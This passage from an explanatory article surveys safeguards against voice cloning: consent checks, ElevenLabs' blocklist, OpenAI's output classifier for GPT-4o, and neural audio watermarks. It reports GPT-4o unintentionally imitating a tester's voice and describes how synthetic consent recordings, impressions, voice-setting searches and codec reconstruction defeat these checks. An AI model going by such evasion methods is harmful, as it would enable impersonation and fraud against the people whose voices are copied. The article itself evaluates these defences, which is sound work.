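Google also limits how long a clone lasts. A project can store up to 200 custom voices, and Google deletes any that nobody has used for a year. This gives a speaker some protection against a clone that a customer has forgotten about, but none against one in regular use, because every use restarts the year. Customers who don't want Google to store the voice can receive a key to keep themselves, which expires after seven days.

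### What a forger still needs

Every check that compares two recordings assumes that the second is hard to produce without the speaker. That was reasonable in 2015, but zero-shot voice cloning is designed to produce new sentences in a speaker's voice without the speaker. NBC Miami's remark about Descript, that a careful company's check is only as strong as the most careless alternative, therefore applies to all these services. The alternatives now include free models that people can run at home.

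Asking the speaker to read a new phrase does not stop synthetic speech, because a clone can read any text. Providers could add a detector for replayed or synthetic audio, but Speechify and xAI do not mention one when they describe their checks. A video call with staff would be harder to fake, but much too expensive for a service that promises a clone in two minutes.

Consent checks can also fail without any technical attack. A speaker may read the phrase under pressure from an employer or a relative, or without understanding that the clone can say anything. A child can also read the phrase aloud. Speechify asks for the speaker's full name, but the customer supplies it and the procedure doesn't verify it.

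A speaker can give real consent without knowing what the clone will say or how long the customer will keep it, even if the consent statement names the model or the customer. A provider could make the agreement clearer by adding the purpose and an end date to the statement, for example "for the audiobook of this novel, until the end of 2027". A voice check can't detect whether the customer later uses the clone for something else, so the provider would need another way to notice that.

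### Cost, records and people who never signed up

The usual reply to these objections is that a consent check can help even if it can be beaten. If a service only asks users to tick a box, a forger needs one clip and a few seconds. If it issues a phrase to read aloud and compares the voices, the forger needs the speaker's cooperation or a second cloning tool, and must repeat the process for each new victim. As with withholding a model, the extra effort is more likely to deter a prankster than an organised gang.

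As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 customers each upload a stranger's voice and read the phrase in their own, and the verification model's false match rate is 1 in 1,000. About one of them would get a clone, whereas a consent checkbox would let all 1,000 through. If the model also wrongly rejected 2% of honest speakers, those people would have to record again. This example leaves out customers who submit a convincing imitation, who are the most likely to do serious harm. Speechify and xAI give no error rates for their checks, so outsiders can't redo the calculation with real figures.

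Consent checks also leave a record. Speechify's *Voice cloning consent* states that the company keeps the consent recording as evidence, together with the name the customer gave. The company also restricts cloning to paid plans, so an investigator should normally have a payment to trace as well as an account. If somebody links a fraudulent clip to Speechify, the investigator can ask which customer made the voice and listen to the supposed consent.

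The record's usefulness depends on what the provider knows about the customer and how long it keeps the material. A false name and a throwaway email address don't identify the customer. xAI removes a voice's underlying audio when the customer deletes the voice, which protects privacy but could hinder an investigation unless the company keeps a separate copy of the passphrase.

A forged consent recording can also hurt the victim. If somebody passes the check with a synthetic voice, the provider has a file in which the victim seems to give permission. The victim then has to prove that the recording is fake, perhaps to a company whose software has already accepted it as real. This problem doesn't arise when the customer only ticks a box to confirm consent. Providers should treat the recording as evidence of what a customer submitted, not as proof that the speaker agreed.

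For most people, the strongest argument for these checks is that they work by default. A schoolteacher with a few lessons on YouTube has no reason to know that Speechify exists, but if a pupil uploads one of her lessons, the service refuses to clone her voice unless it also receives the new phrase in a matching voice. With removal requests, she would have to find each service and apply to it.

A consent check compares the two recordings that the customer supplies, so the company doesn't have to store a person's voice in advance, as it would for a blocklist. The company needs to keep a lasting record only for people who consented.

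## Blocklists and output filters based on speaker verification

ElevenLabs, one of the companies in the Consumer Reports test, also screens uploaded recordings against a blocklist of prominent people. OpenAI instead filtered the audio that its GPT-4o model generated, checking whether it matched one of a few permitted voices.

### ElevenLabs' list of prominent people

According to ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026), the company checks samples that customers upload for cloning against "No Go Voices", a safeguard that covers public officials, political candidates, celebrities and other widely recognised figures. If a sample matches, the customer cannot create the voice.

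The list has grown since ElevenLabs introduced it. The company's help page *What are No-Go Voices?* now refers to "prominent public figures", while what looks like an older version referred to political figures, including those active in American and British elections. *An update on our preparation for elections* (2024), published shortly before the US election that November, put the list at "hundreds" of politicians and celebrities. ElevenLabs' 2026 account gives no number.

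ElevenLabs chooses the names itself, drawing on its own monitoring, current events, user reports and outside intelligence, and reviews the list as new election campaigns begin. It does not describe any way for a person to apply. Someone who discovers an unauthorised clone can complain, and in *Are there any restrictions on what voices I can upload* ElevenLabs promises to review known infringements and act on them, but by then the clone exists. ElevenLabs (2025) also announced a partnership with AILAS, a Japanese non-profit, that lets Japanese voice actors mark their voices as authorised for AI use. This register helps customers find voices they may use, but it does not help an actor who wants no clone at all.

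Everyone else depends on the consent check. ElevenLabs has one of the stricter checks, called Voice CAPTCHA, which uses a newly generated script and a voice comparison. ElevenLabs' *Safety* mentions such verification as a condition for using its Professional Voice Cloning tool, but does not say whether the quicker cloning option also requires it.

If a blocklist wrongly flags an honest customer's request, the provider can act against the customer as well as refuse the clone. In 2024 ElevenLabs said that it monitored users who tried to generate blocked voices and took action against them. The company accepts that its safeguards sometimes stop legitimate users and miss malicious ones, but it doesn't publish how often. It also doesn't disclose its verification model or match threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether the list stops nearly all clones of a listed politician or only the obvious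 ones.

### OpenAI's check on GPT-4o's own voice

GPT-4o takes in speech and produces speech with a single neural network. The user's voice therefore enters the model along with the words, and the model can go on speaking in that voice, much as Qwen3-TTS continues a reference recording. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the model did this unintentionally in rare cases during testing. The Decoder's *GPT-4o's unexpected party trick* describes an example in which the model shouted "No!" and then continued in a voice like the tester's.

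An input blocklist could not have prevented this, because the tester was speaking to the model normally and nobody had asked for a clone. OpenAI instead trained GPT-4o on example answers in its preset voices and added a separate classifier that checked the output as the model spoke. If the voice did not match the preset the user had chosen, the classifier blocked the output and the conversation ended.

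OpenAI measured the classifier's precision and recall. Recall is the share of real deviations that the classifier caught, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct:

| Language of the conversation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

The test material included other preset voices, clips in which the model had picked up a voice from the prompt, and recordings of people. OpenAI concluded that the classifier caught every "meaningful" deviation but did not define "meaningful". It also acknowledged that the filter cut off conversations in languages other than English more often than necessary.

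A recall of 1.0 in an internal test is a good result, though it covers only the kinds of deviation that OpenAI included. The precision figure is harder to interpret because it depends on how common deviations were in the test. If OpenAI used 1,000 conversations in which the voice strayed and 1,000 in which it did not, a precision of 0.96 would mean about 42 false alarms, or 4.2% of the normal conversations. At the same recall and false-alarm rate, a filter running on 100,000 real conversations, ten of which go wrong, would catch all ten and cut off about 4,200 others. OpenAI doesn't give the mix, so the true false-alarm rate can't be calculated from the precision and may be far lower.

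These figures are historical. OpenAI has since switched its default to a newer generation of voice models, which the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) introduced in July 2026. A classifier tuned to GPT-4o's output in 2024 may behave differently on the newer models' output.

### Why permitting a few voices is easier

OpenAI's filter only had to check whether the output was still in the voice the user had selected. This required one comparison, however many people might want protection. OpenAI also had the actors' cooperation and could generate as much audio in each preset voice as it liked, so it could tune the classifier on the same kind of audio it would later check. A blocklist operator, by contrast, may have to work from a politician's speeches and interviews, recorded in different rooms over many years.

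Doubtful cases are also easier to handle with OpenAI's filter. It stops if it can't confirm the permitted voice, so a person OpenAI has never heard of gets the same protection as a president. A blocklist has to let unfamiliar voices through, because most customers of a cloning service have unfamiliar voices. Someone who wants a clone of the president also has good reason to make it sound slightly less like the president's blocklist entry, but no reason to make it sound like one of OpenAI's presets.

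OpenAI could use this method because GPT-4o's users could not supply their own voices. A cloning service could adopt part of it by comparing each finished clip with the voice the customer registered. This check would catch a model drifting into another voice, but it would not help a victim whose voice the customer had registered with a forged consent recording, because the filter would treat that voice as permitted.

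### What each added name costs

The rule of thumb for wrongful hits, false match rate times list length, is too rough for long lists. For a better estimate, suppose that a single comparison wrongly matches two different people with probability $f$. The chance that it correctly finds no match is $1-f$. An innocent customer gets through a list of $N$ voices only if all $N$ comparisons find no match, so if the comparisons are independent, the list blocks that customer with probability

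$$P = 1-(1-f)^N$$

For a list of 1,000 voices and a false match rate of 0.1% per comparison, the probability $P$ that an honest customer's voice falsely matches at least one listed voice is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The service would be unusable for most honest customers, even though the error rate sounds excellent for a single comparison.

| False match rate per comparison | 100 voices | 500 voices | 1,000 voices | 10,000 voices |
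|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 39% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The middle row shows the highest false match rate NIST allows for biometric logins. A provider with 1,000 voices on its blocklist would need a rate ten times lower to wrongly block no more than 1% of customers.

Suppose 10,000 customers each upload a sample, and ten of the samples belong to listed politicians. Even with a false-positive rate of 9.5%, the filter would wrongly stop about 950 customers and correctly stop at most ten. About 99 of every 100 refusals would be mistakes, and staff handling complaints would soon learn to assume that the customer was telling the truth.

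This is one reason to limit a blocklist to prominent people, as ElevenLabs does and OpenAI proposed for its no-go list. A list that accepted removal requests from anybody could quickly reach 10,000 names.

### Why the errors come in clusters

The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, but they all use the same uploaded recording, and many of the listed voices resemble one another. A customer who sounds like one middle-aged male newsreader probably sounds like several.

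In *VoxWatch*, Peri, Sadjadi and Garcia-Romero (2023) used recordings of celebrity interviews to measure how list size affects errors. They compared five seconds of speech with lists of 5 to 1,210 people and took the highest score. With an openly available verification model, and the threshold set at each list size to miss 5% of listed speakers, false alarms rose from 2.4% of unlisted speakers at 50 names to 16.1% at 500. If the errors for different names had been independent, the rate at 500 would have been about 21.6%.

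The formula therefore exaggerated the problem somewhat, but it was right about the direction. Using a better model helped more than the clustering did. A larger network that the team trained itself had a false-alarm rate of 3.7% at 1,210 names, and adjusting its scores for recording quality cut that by about a fifth. Longer recordings also reduced errors, though there was little further gain after 30 seconds. A blocklist will therefore be less accurate at a service that lets customers clone a voice from three seconds of audio.

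Clustering is much stronger among people with trained voices. Kato (2026), in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, built a list of about 1,100 Japanese voice actors and tested it with real speech from 65 freelance actors who were not on it. A general verification model, trained on English celebrity interviews, wrongly matched 48.9% of the recordings to somebody on the list. A model trained on Japanese voice actors wrongly matched 17.5%. Kato used a fairly loose threshold, set at the equal error rate on real speech. A provider that wanted to avoid wrongly blocking customers would use a stricter threshold, which would produce fewer false matches but miss more clones.

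Kato also found that an average of 3.9 innocent actors per recording scored above the threshold, apparently with the general model. If these wrong matches had been spread randomly across the recordings, about 98% of them would have matched at least one actor. Only about half did, so those recordings averaged eight wrong matches each.

When errors cluster, the blocklist refuses a customer with a common type of voice every time, while many others never notice it. Under the independent formula, every customer would run the same risk, and a refused customer might succeed with another recording.

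Errors can also affect some groups more than others. The general model mistook the speaker for another actor in 24.5% of Kato's recordings of women and 6.3% of those of men. The gap disappeared with the model trained on voice actors (2.1% and 2.9%). Kato had gender labels for only 458 actors and warns that the size of the gap depends on who else is on the list, but a provider that uses an existing English-trained model for a Japanese service should expect some gap. The voice-actor model's developers reportedly trained it on clips from commercial visual novels, a type of story-based video game, without the actors' consent.

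### When the voice on the list is real and the clip is synthetic

Another difficulty for output filters is that they usually compare a generated clip with embeddings of real speech. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, trained three open-source systems on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers. They tested the clones on a verification model with a strict threshold, set for a false match rate of 0.01% on real speech. The model accepted 43.1%, 56.2% and 82.7% of the three systems' clones as the person they imitated.

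Hong and colleagues present this as a danger to banks, which want the model to reject clones. An output filter instead needs the model to recognise clones so that it can block them. With the same model and threshold, the filter would miss between 17% and 57% of them. By the independent formula, a filter this strict with 1,000 names on its blocklist would still block nearly one innocent customer in ten.

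*Extracting Voice Styles from Frozen TTS Models via Gradient-Based Inverse Optimization* (2026) describes a search that starts from the preset voice closest to a chosen person's and adjusts the speech model's voice settings until the output resembles that person, without changing the model. A verification model with a 1.0% error rate on real speakers accepted 51.7% of the resulting voices as the target, compared with 1.4% of the starting presets. When the researchers loosened the threshold to allow 5% false matches, acceptance rose to 89.1%. The method also gets around an input blocklist if the provider lets users adjust the voice settings directly, because users never upload the target's voice for the blocklist to check.

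A clip may score below the threshold because it is a bad imitation, and missing it would then do little harm. Kato's results suggest that this only partly explains the low scores. When Kato compared clones with one another, a clone's closest neighbour was another clone of the same actor 96% to 99% of the time. The embeddings evidently contained the actor's identity, but synthesis had shifted them away from those of the real recordings.

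Raising or lowering the threshold doesn't correct that shift. The table gives Kato's results for Seed-VC, a system that converts one person's recorded speech into another person's voice. Kato used it to imitate 120 of the listed actors:

| Threshold | General model: right actor above threshold | General model: wrong actor ranked first, above threshold | Voice-actor model: right actor above threshold | Voice-actor model: wrong actor ranked first, above threshold |
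|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rate | 68.2% | 19.0% | 81.8% | 1.5% |
| 10% false matches on real speech | 35.0% | 5.4% | 76.1% | 0.4% |
| 1% false matches on real speech | 14.2% | 0.3% | 57.1% | 0.0% |

A blocklist works slightly better than these figures suggest, because it refuses a clone of one listed actor even if it mistakes the voice for that of another listed actor. This makes little difference at the strictest threshold, where the general model would let about 85% of the clones through. Lertpetchpun and colleagues likewise found that a filter failed at its default threshold.

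The voice-actor model did better throughout, so the choice of verification model matters more here than the exact threshold. A provider could also set a separate threshold for each listed person. With the general model, the best thresholds ranged from 0.60 to 0.75, and for 63% of the actors, one shared threshold missed more than a fifth of their genuine recordings.

Another remedy is for the provider to clone each protected person with its own model and store embeddings of the clones next to the real ones. The provider would then have to clone the people who least want to be cloned. Kato faced the same conflict, and cloned actors without their consent to measure the problem but kept the audio private. Kato recommends correcting the stored voices for the shift, but did not test a complete system.

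Background noise probably makes speaker verification less reliable, though the evidence in Hong and colleagues' paper concerns a related tool, a detector that separates real from synthetic speech. Moderate noise raised the detector's equal error rate from 0.83% to 16.24%, and training with noisy examples brought it down to 2.55%. A verification model may react differently, but a provider still takes a risk if it tests its blocklist on studio recordings and then applies it to clips from holiday videos.

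### Sound-alikes and impressions

Improving the verification model cannot settle what a provider should do about people who naturally sound alike. Suppose a retired bus driver has always sounded like a senator and wants to clone his own voice before throat surgery. A blocklist that includes the senator will block his request, even if it measures resemblance perfectly.

A voice that belongs to nobody can also match a listed actor. Kato generated 60 voices from written descriptions, without any reference recording. The general model matched 16.7% of them to a listed actor and the voice-actor model 11.7%. If a service such as OpenAI's prompt-to-voice enforced a no-go list this way, it would refuse some customers who described an invented character because the voice matched an actor they had never heard of. The two models flagged no voices in common, so requiring both to agree would have removed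 every false match in this small sample, but it would also have let through any clone that only one of them recognised.

Impressions cause the opposite problem. A comedian can upload a recording of himself imitating the president, and he may fool an audience without reproducing the traits that verification models use to identify a speaker. If the recording doesn't match the president's blocklist entry, the comedian gets a clone that sounds like the president to listeners. Some evidence suggests that performers can move a long way from their normal voices. In an experiment by Yamamoto and colleagues, which Kato describes, ten voice actresses read the same text as different characters. The verification model's equal error rate was 2.60% when it compared recordings in the same style and 25.10% across styles. A clip of an actress in character could therefore easily get past her own blocklist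 entry, but the experiment doesn't show how close an impressionist can come to someone else's voice.

ElevenLabs says its safeguard blocks clones that "approximate" the voices of prominent people, which suggests that the company puts more weight on resemblance than on who made the recording. This is sensible for protecting the public, since a fake call deceives a voter equally whether the voice was cloned from the president or from a comedian's impression. But it is unfair to a bus driver who happens to sound like the president, and it also blocks parody.

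Human reviewers could examine the doubtful cases, at some expense. The general model's misidentification rate fell from 13.3% to 4.4% when Kato set aside the half of the recordings on which its confidence was lowest, but someone would have to listen to that half. Listeners also make mistakes. Kato cites an experiment by Hayashi and colleagues in which 798 regular viewers of a VTuber, a performer who appears online as an animated character, heard that performer's voice and another person's. 56% of them thought the two voices were the same speaker. Each viewer judged only one such pair, so the figure is preliminary.

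A live consent check can help the bus driver show that the voice in his sample is his own, because he can read a new script in it. The comedian can also pass if he keeps up the impression while he reads. If a provider exempts everyone who passes from its blocklist, it will exempt good impressionists too, but without exemptions some people cannot clone their own voices. A provider could instead allow the clone and restrict its use. ElevenLabs said in 2024 that it had a classifier for political content, so it could let a senator's sound-alike narrate a cookbook but refuse a campaign speech. The company does not describe any such exemption.

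## Watermarks added to the audio and watermarks trained into the weights

Cloned clips can still reach the public, because a good impression can get past a blocklist and a forged recording can get past a consent check. To help victims trace these clips, a provider can watermark everything its model generates, as OpenAI did for the partners who tested Voice Engine. Marking the audio is harder when people run the model on their own computers, so some researchers have tried to build the watermark into the weights.

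### Training an embedder and a detector together

Older audio watermarks used hand-written rules for altering certain frequencies. A neural watermark replaces the rules with two networks. The embedder encodes a message in a piece of audio by changing the sound very slightly, and the detector estimates the message from the changed audio. Engineers train the two together, penalising errors in the message and differences from the original sound. They must balance the two penalties, because a stronger signal is easier to read but also easier to hear.

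An embedder trained only on clean files might hide the message in details that MP3 compression discards, so engineers damage the audio between the embedder and the detector during training. Li, Liu and Lin (2025) call this step an attack simulator in *SOLIDO*, a watermark for diffusion-based speech models. Their simulator leaves about a fifth of the training clips unchanged and applies noise, an echo, a cut or dither (faint noise that masks rounding errors) to the rest, each equally often. The networks learn a signal that survives these kinds of damage, but it may not survive others that were left out of training.

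The simplest detectors only detect whether a watermark is present. Others recover a message made of bits, each 0 or 1. A 16-bit message has 65,536 possible values. Researchers usually report bit accuracy, the share of bits the detector reads correctly. Guessing gets half of them right, so an accuracy of 0.5 means the message is gone.

A detector for a 16-bit watermark outputs 16 bits even when a recording is unmarked, so the provider has to decide how many must match its message before it counts the clip as its own. If the bits from unmarked audio behave like coin tosses, at least 13 will match in 1.06% of clips, and at least 14 in 0.21%. A provider that accepts at most 1% false alarms must require at least 14 matches. Longer messages make chance matches rarer. At least three-quarters of the bits will match by chance in 3.8% of clips with a 16-bit message, but in fewer than one in a million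 with a 100-bit message.

### What a detected mark can establish

*Learning to Watermark Speech Synthesis Against Model-Driven Reconstruction* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates two uses of a message recovered from a watermark. Provenance verification links a clip to the model that made it. Source attribution identifies the customer who requested the clip, which requires a different message for each customer. For example, a fraudster might clone a woman's voice at a hosted service and use it to call her father. If the father recorded the call, the service can try to read the message and find the fraudster's account, but only after he has heard the call.

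Like a consent check, a watermark covers people who have never asked for protection. But an authorised audiobook carries the same kind of mark as a fraudulent call, so detecting it doesn't show whether the speaker agreed to the use of their voice.

A clip without a watermark may be a genuine recording, but it may also come from a model that adds no watermark, or someone may have removed the mark. A newsroom that treated unmarked audio as real would therefore be easy to fool.

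A watermark can also make a genuine recording look synthetic. Li and colleagues note that methods which mark finished audio work on natural recordings as well as synthetic ones. Anyone with access to a tool that does this could watermark a genuine recording of a politician accepting a bribe, and the politician could then dismiss it as fake.

In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) forged a text watermark using only a model's watermarked answers. They collected answers from Meta's chat model, Llama 2-Chat, discarded the refusals, and trained another model on the rest. The imitation gave harmful answers to 71% of the test questions, while Llama 2-Chat gave none. A typical harmful answer scored so high on the watermark test that unmarked text would score as high only 0.2% of the time. Gu and colleagues concluded that nobody should use a watermark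 to blame a particular model. The warning matters even more when a watermark's message identifies a particular customer.

### Why a separate step is optional in open code

Ren, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *P2Mark*, sort audio watermarks by where the message enters:

| Type | How the message enters | What a user with the code can do |
|---|---|---|
| Audio-level | A separate network marks the finished audio | Save the audio before that network runs |
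| Feature-level | The model combines the message with its internal features before producing sound | Remove or change the message in the code |
| Parameter-level | The publisher changes the weights before release | Alter or replace the weights |

All three can protect hosted output. A user who runs the model on their own computer can leave out an audio-level or feature-level mark as easily as a blocklist. The same is true of VibeVoice's watermark if a separate step adds it.

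The same problem affects watermarks that work through the model's choice of audio codes, because a user who runs the model with ordinary sampling code gets unmarked audio. Many of these watermarks adapt a method from text. At each step, a secret key divides the possible codes into a "green" and a "red" list, and the software makes green codes slightly more likely. The detector then checks whether the clip contains too many green codes to be a coincidence. This is harder with audio because the detector has to convert the sound back into codes and may not recover the original ones. *Hidden in Plain Tokens* (2026) tests this kind of watermark on Moshi, a conversational speech model, and MusicGen, a music model. *MARC* (2026) extends the method from a yes/no answer to a multi-bit message, and reports that the message survived both the codecs tested and attempts to overwrite it.

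### P2Mark: a message merged into the decoder

Ren and colleagues put the message into the weights of the waveform decoder, the last part of a speech model, which produces the sound. One of their two versions uses HiFi-GAN, a decoder that starts from a mel-spectrogram (a chart of how much energy the speech has at each pitch over time). The other uses HiFi-Codec, which starts from audio codes, as the decoder in Qwen3-TTS does.

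They begin with a finished decoder and freeze its weights. They then add a small trainable adapter to its layers by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that expresses a change to a large table of weights $W_0$ as the product of two much smaller tables, $B$ and $A$. P2Mark inserts a third table, $S$, which depends on the message:

$$W_{\text{marked}} = W_0 + BSA, \qquad S = \mathrm{diag}\Big(\mathbf{1} + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{l}}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1} e_i\Big)$$

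Here $l$ is the number of bits, $w_i$ is the bit in position $i$, and $e_i$ is a list of numbers that the system learns for that position. The system adds $e_i$ to the diagonal of $S$ if $w_i$ is 1 and adds nothing if it is 0, so different messages change the weights differently.

The messages vary at random during training, so the adapter learns to carry any of them. Before release, the publisher chooses one message, calculates $BSA$, adds it to the original weights and publishes only the sum. The downloaded decoder has no message setting for a user to change. The publisher can give the next version a new message without retraining, and can later tell which version produced a clip.

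Training has two main aims. The watermark loss penalises the detector's mistakes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{WM} = -\sum_{i=1}^{l}\big[w_i \log \hat w_i + (1-w_i)\log(1-\hat w_i)\big]$$

$\hat w_i$ is the probability the detector assigns to a 1 in position $i$. If the correct bit is 1, a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30. The generation loss keeps the speech natural by comparing the output's mel-spectrogram with the original's and by using another network, trained to distinguish real from generated audio, to find remaining flaws.

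Improving the speech can damage the watermark. Ren and colleagues deal with this by comparing gradients. A gradient lists how much a loss would rise if each weight rose slightly, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. If the generation gradient $g_{gen}$ and the watermark gradient $g_{wm}$ are more than 90 degrees apart, a step that helps the speech would harm the watermark. The system then removes the conflicting part:

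$$\tilde g_{gen} = g_{gen} - \frac{g_{gen}\cdot g_{wm}}{g_{wm}\cdot g_{wm}}\,g_{wm}$$

In a decoder with only two weights, $g_{wm}$ might be (1, 0) and $g_{gen}$ might be (−2, 3). Lowering the first weight would improve the watermark, but raising it would improve the speech. The formula turns $g_{gen}$ into (0, 3), so the next step leaves the first weight alone and improves the speech by changing the second. A small enough step doesn't harm the watermark.

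This correction, called gradient orthogonal projection, made a modest difference. Ren and colleagues had the marked decoders rebuild 1,000 clips of recorded speech, each lasting one to ten seconds, and measured sound quality with PESQ, an automatic score for which higher is better. Without watermarks, HiFi-GAN scored 3.25 and HiFi-Codec 3.52.

| Decoder and message length | PESQ with projection | PESQ without | Bit accuracy with projection | Bit accuracy without |
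|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiFi-GAN, 16 bits | 3.21 | 3.18 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| HiFi-GAN, 32 bits | 3.04 | 2.94 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| HiFi-Codec, 16 bits | 3.48 | 3.36 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| HiFi-Codec, 32 bits | 3.42 | 3.29 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Training struggled to converge at 64 bits, so the method can't yet use the long messages that make detection more certain.

Ren and colleagues also damaged the finished audio in twelve ways. Bit accuracy stayed at 0.98 or higher for nine of them, including MP3 compression, echo and cutting the clip in half, even though the training included no simulated damage. White noise reduced it to 0.60 for HiFi-GAN and 0.55 for HiFi-Codec. A filter that removed everything above 500 Hz, which also badly muffles the speech, reduced both to 0.50, probably because the message sits in the higher frequencies. AudioSeal, an audio-level watermark tested for comparison, failed on the same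 filter and scored 0.63 after AAC compression, where P2Mark scored 1.00.

SOLIDO also trains a LoRA adapter but keeps the message outside the weights. A small encoder converts the message into numbers and adds them to the random noise a diffusion model starts from. Li and colleagues report average accuracies of up to 99.20% after single distortions and 98.43% after combinations. A hosted service could conveniently embed a new message with each request. Someone running the code could leave out the encoder and start from ordinary noise, in which case the audio would probably contain no message to detect.

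### P2Mark and further training

Ren and colleagues claim that even attackers who have the code and weights "remain unable to remove or tamper with" P2Mark's message. In their conclusion, they say more cautiously that users can't remove it by simply altering the code, and the experiments support only this weaker claim. All twelve attacks changed the finished audio rather than the weights. Ren and colleagues did not train the marked decoder further to see whether the message survived. They leave to future work attacks by people who can inspect the weights, which includes anyone who downloads an open model.

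In 2023, Gu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, an open language model, to produce watermarked text without special sampling code. The watermark survived changes to the sampling settings and moderate editing of the text, but it disappeared after they trained the model further on ordinary web text.

*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to watermark a language model's weights by adding a small random number to its preference for each token (a word or part of a word). Tokens with positive numbers then appear slightly more often, and the detector adds up the numbers for all the different tokens in a text. About 300 tokens are enough for detection. In the strongest attack the paper describes, random changes to the weights lowered the detection rate to 50% only after reducing the text's quality score to 0 out of 100.

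Christ and colleagues also prove that an attacker can't remove the mark without spoiling the text. This does not overturn the 2023 result, because the proof assumes that the attacker knows little about good text beyond what the marked model reveals, and a user who trains the model on a large collection of good text adds that knowledge. Random changes to the weights are also a weaker test than training, which changes them in a useful direction.

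Whether speech models would behave the same way depends partly on what the user trains. Someone who adapts a speech model to a new voice may not train the decoder. For instance, *Watermarking Training Data of Music Generation Models* (2024) describes fine-tuning MusicGen with its audio tokenizer frozen. A mark in a frozen decoder would not change. P2Mark might therefore survive ordinary fine-tuning quite well but fail if a user deliberately trained the decoder on unmarked speech.

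*LambdaMark* (2026) gives some support for the second half of that guess. Its watermark passed from marked recordings into three audio models fine-tuned on them. If a model can pick up a watermark from its training audio, it can plausibly lose one in the same way. LambdaMark could also help a voice actor show that somebody had trained a model on her published recordings, but it wouldn't help with zero-shot voice cloning, which involves no such training.

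An attacker may be able to avoid a watermark in the weights without training anything. HiFi-GAN is publicly available, so if a publisher watermarked a copy of it, an attacker could swap in the unmarked original, provided that the original accepts the same mel-spectrograms. A publisher could make this harder by designing its own decoder and never releasing an unmarked version.

### Passing marked speech through another model

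An attacker can also process the marked model's output without changing the model. A neural codec compresses speech into codes and rebuilds it, and a vocoder can rebuild it from a mel-spectrogram. Both keep what listeners notice and may discard the watermark. Liu and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with five codecs, seven vocoders and two speech enhancers, which clean up noisy recordings. They assumed the attacker had the published clip but no access to the service that made it.

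The team first placed artificial patterns in speech to see which would survive. The enhancers preserved changes over time better than details at particular frequencies, while results for the codecs varied. No single place to hide a watermark worked against every model, so the team designed THRIVE, a watermark that uses several.

THRIVE adds the watermark message to the speech model's internal features at several stages. It also uses the message to adjust small adapters in later layers, so that the rest of the generation process preserves it. Two detectors then examine the clip, one using the waveform and the other a spectrogram. For each bit, a selector chooses the detector that seems more reliable, based on its confidence and whether its answer stays the same throughout the clip. The team trained the embedder and detectors first, then froze them and trained the selector.

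Liu and colleagues applied THRIVE to Qwen3-TTS and to Dots.tts, a speech model that doesn't use discrete codes, with a 16-bit message in each. After reconstruction, the detector recovered 87.6% of the bits on average, or about 14 of 16. The detection rates, with false alarms limited to 1%, are less reassuring:

| Treatment | AudioSeal | Groot | THRIVE on Qwen3-TTS | THRIVE on Dots.tts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
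| MP3 compression | 98.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| EnCodec (codec) | 0.3% | 100% | 74.8% | 98.6% |
| STCodec (codec) | 0.2% | 100% | 23.0% | 42.2% |
| HiFi-GAN (vocoder) | 0.2% | 98.6% | 60.6% | 24.8% |
| WaveFM (vocoder) | 0.4% | 90.6% | 86.8% | 98.3% |
| FRCRN (enhancer) | 100% | 100% | 79.8% | 37.0% |

Across all 14 reconstruction models and both speech models, THRIVE's detection rate averages about 67%. An attacker would do better than that average suggests, because one who can try several reconstruction models will use whichever removes the mark most often. (The published rates almost exactly match what one gets by requiring 14 correct bits and treating errors as independent, so they may be calculations rather than counts of detected clips.)

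Groot, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, did better on most of these treatments, even where it recovered a smaller share of the bits. After HiFi-GAN, its bit accuracy was 0.725, compared with 0.860 for THRIVE on Qwen3-TTS. But Groot's message has 100 bits, and recovering 72 or 73 of them is much stronger evidence of a watermark than recovering 14 of THRIVE's 16. According to Liu and colleagues, changing Groot's message requires retraining, so a service couldn't easily give each customer a separate one.

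That flexibility is THRIVE's main advantage, and reconstruction weakens it badly. The team simulated a service with 10,000 customers and attributed each clip to the customer whose message was closest to the recovered bits. After everyday processing such as compression, they identified the right customer for 93.2% of clips from Qwen3-TTS and 95.3% from Dots.tts. After reconstruction, the figures fell to 39.4% and 26.6%, which means they attributed most clips to the wrong customer.

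Short messages make such mistakes likely. With 10,000 customers, about 15% of possible 16-bit messages are in use. If the service assigns them at random, a single misread bit will produce another customer's message about 15% of the time. The service could refuse to name anyone without further evidence, which would protect innocent customers but leave more clips untraced.

The watermark also affected sound quality. On Qwen3-TTS, marked speech scored 2.81 on NISQA, an automatic estimate of how listeners would rate it. Two test versions whose messages the detector couldn't read scored about 3.5.

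THRIVE does much better than AudioSeal against codecs and vocoders, where AudioSeal's detector performed close to chance. HiFi-GANw, which Ren and colleagues call the closest method to P2Mark, also puts its message in the weights, and its accuracy fell to between 0.44 and 0.64 after the codecs and vocoders. Liu and colleagues did not test P2Mark, but a message in the weights still has to survive in the audio, where it is exposed to the same attacks as any other watermark.

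*GAMW* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, adds a 16-bit message just before the model produces the waveform. Its reported accuracy is 9.2 percentage points higher than the best competing method's after single distortions and 23.5 points higher after combinations of distortions.

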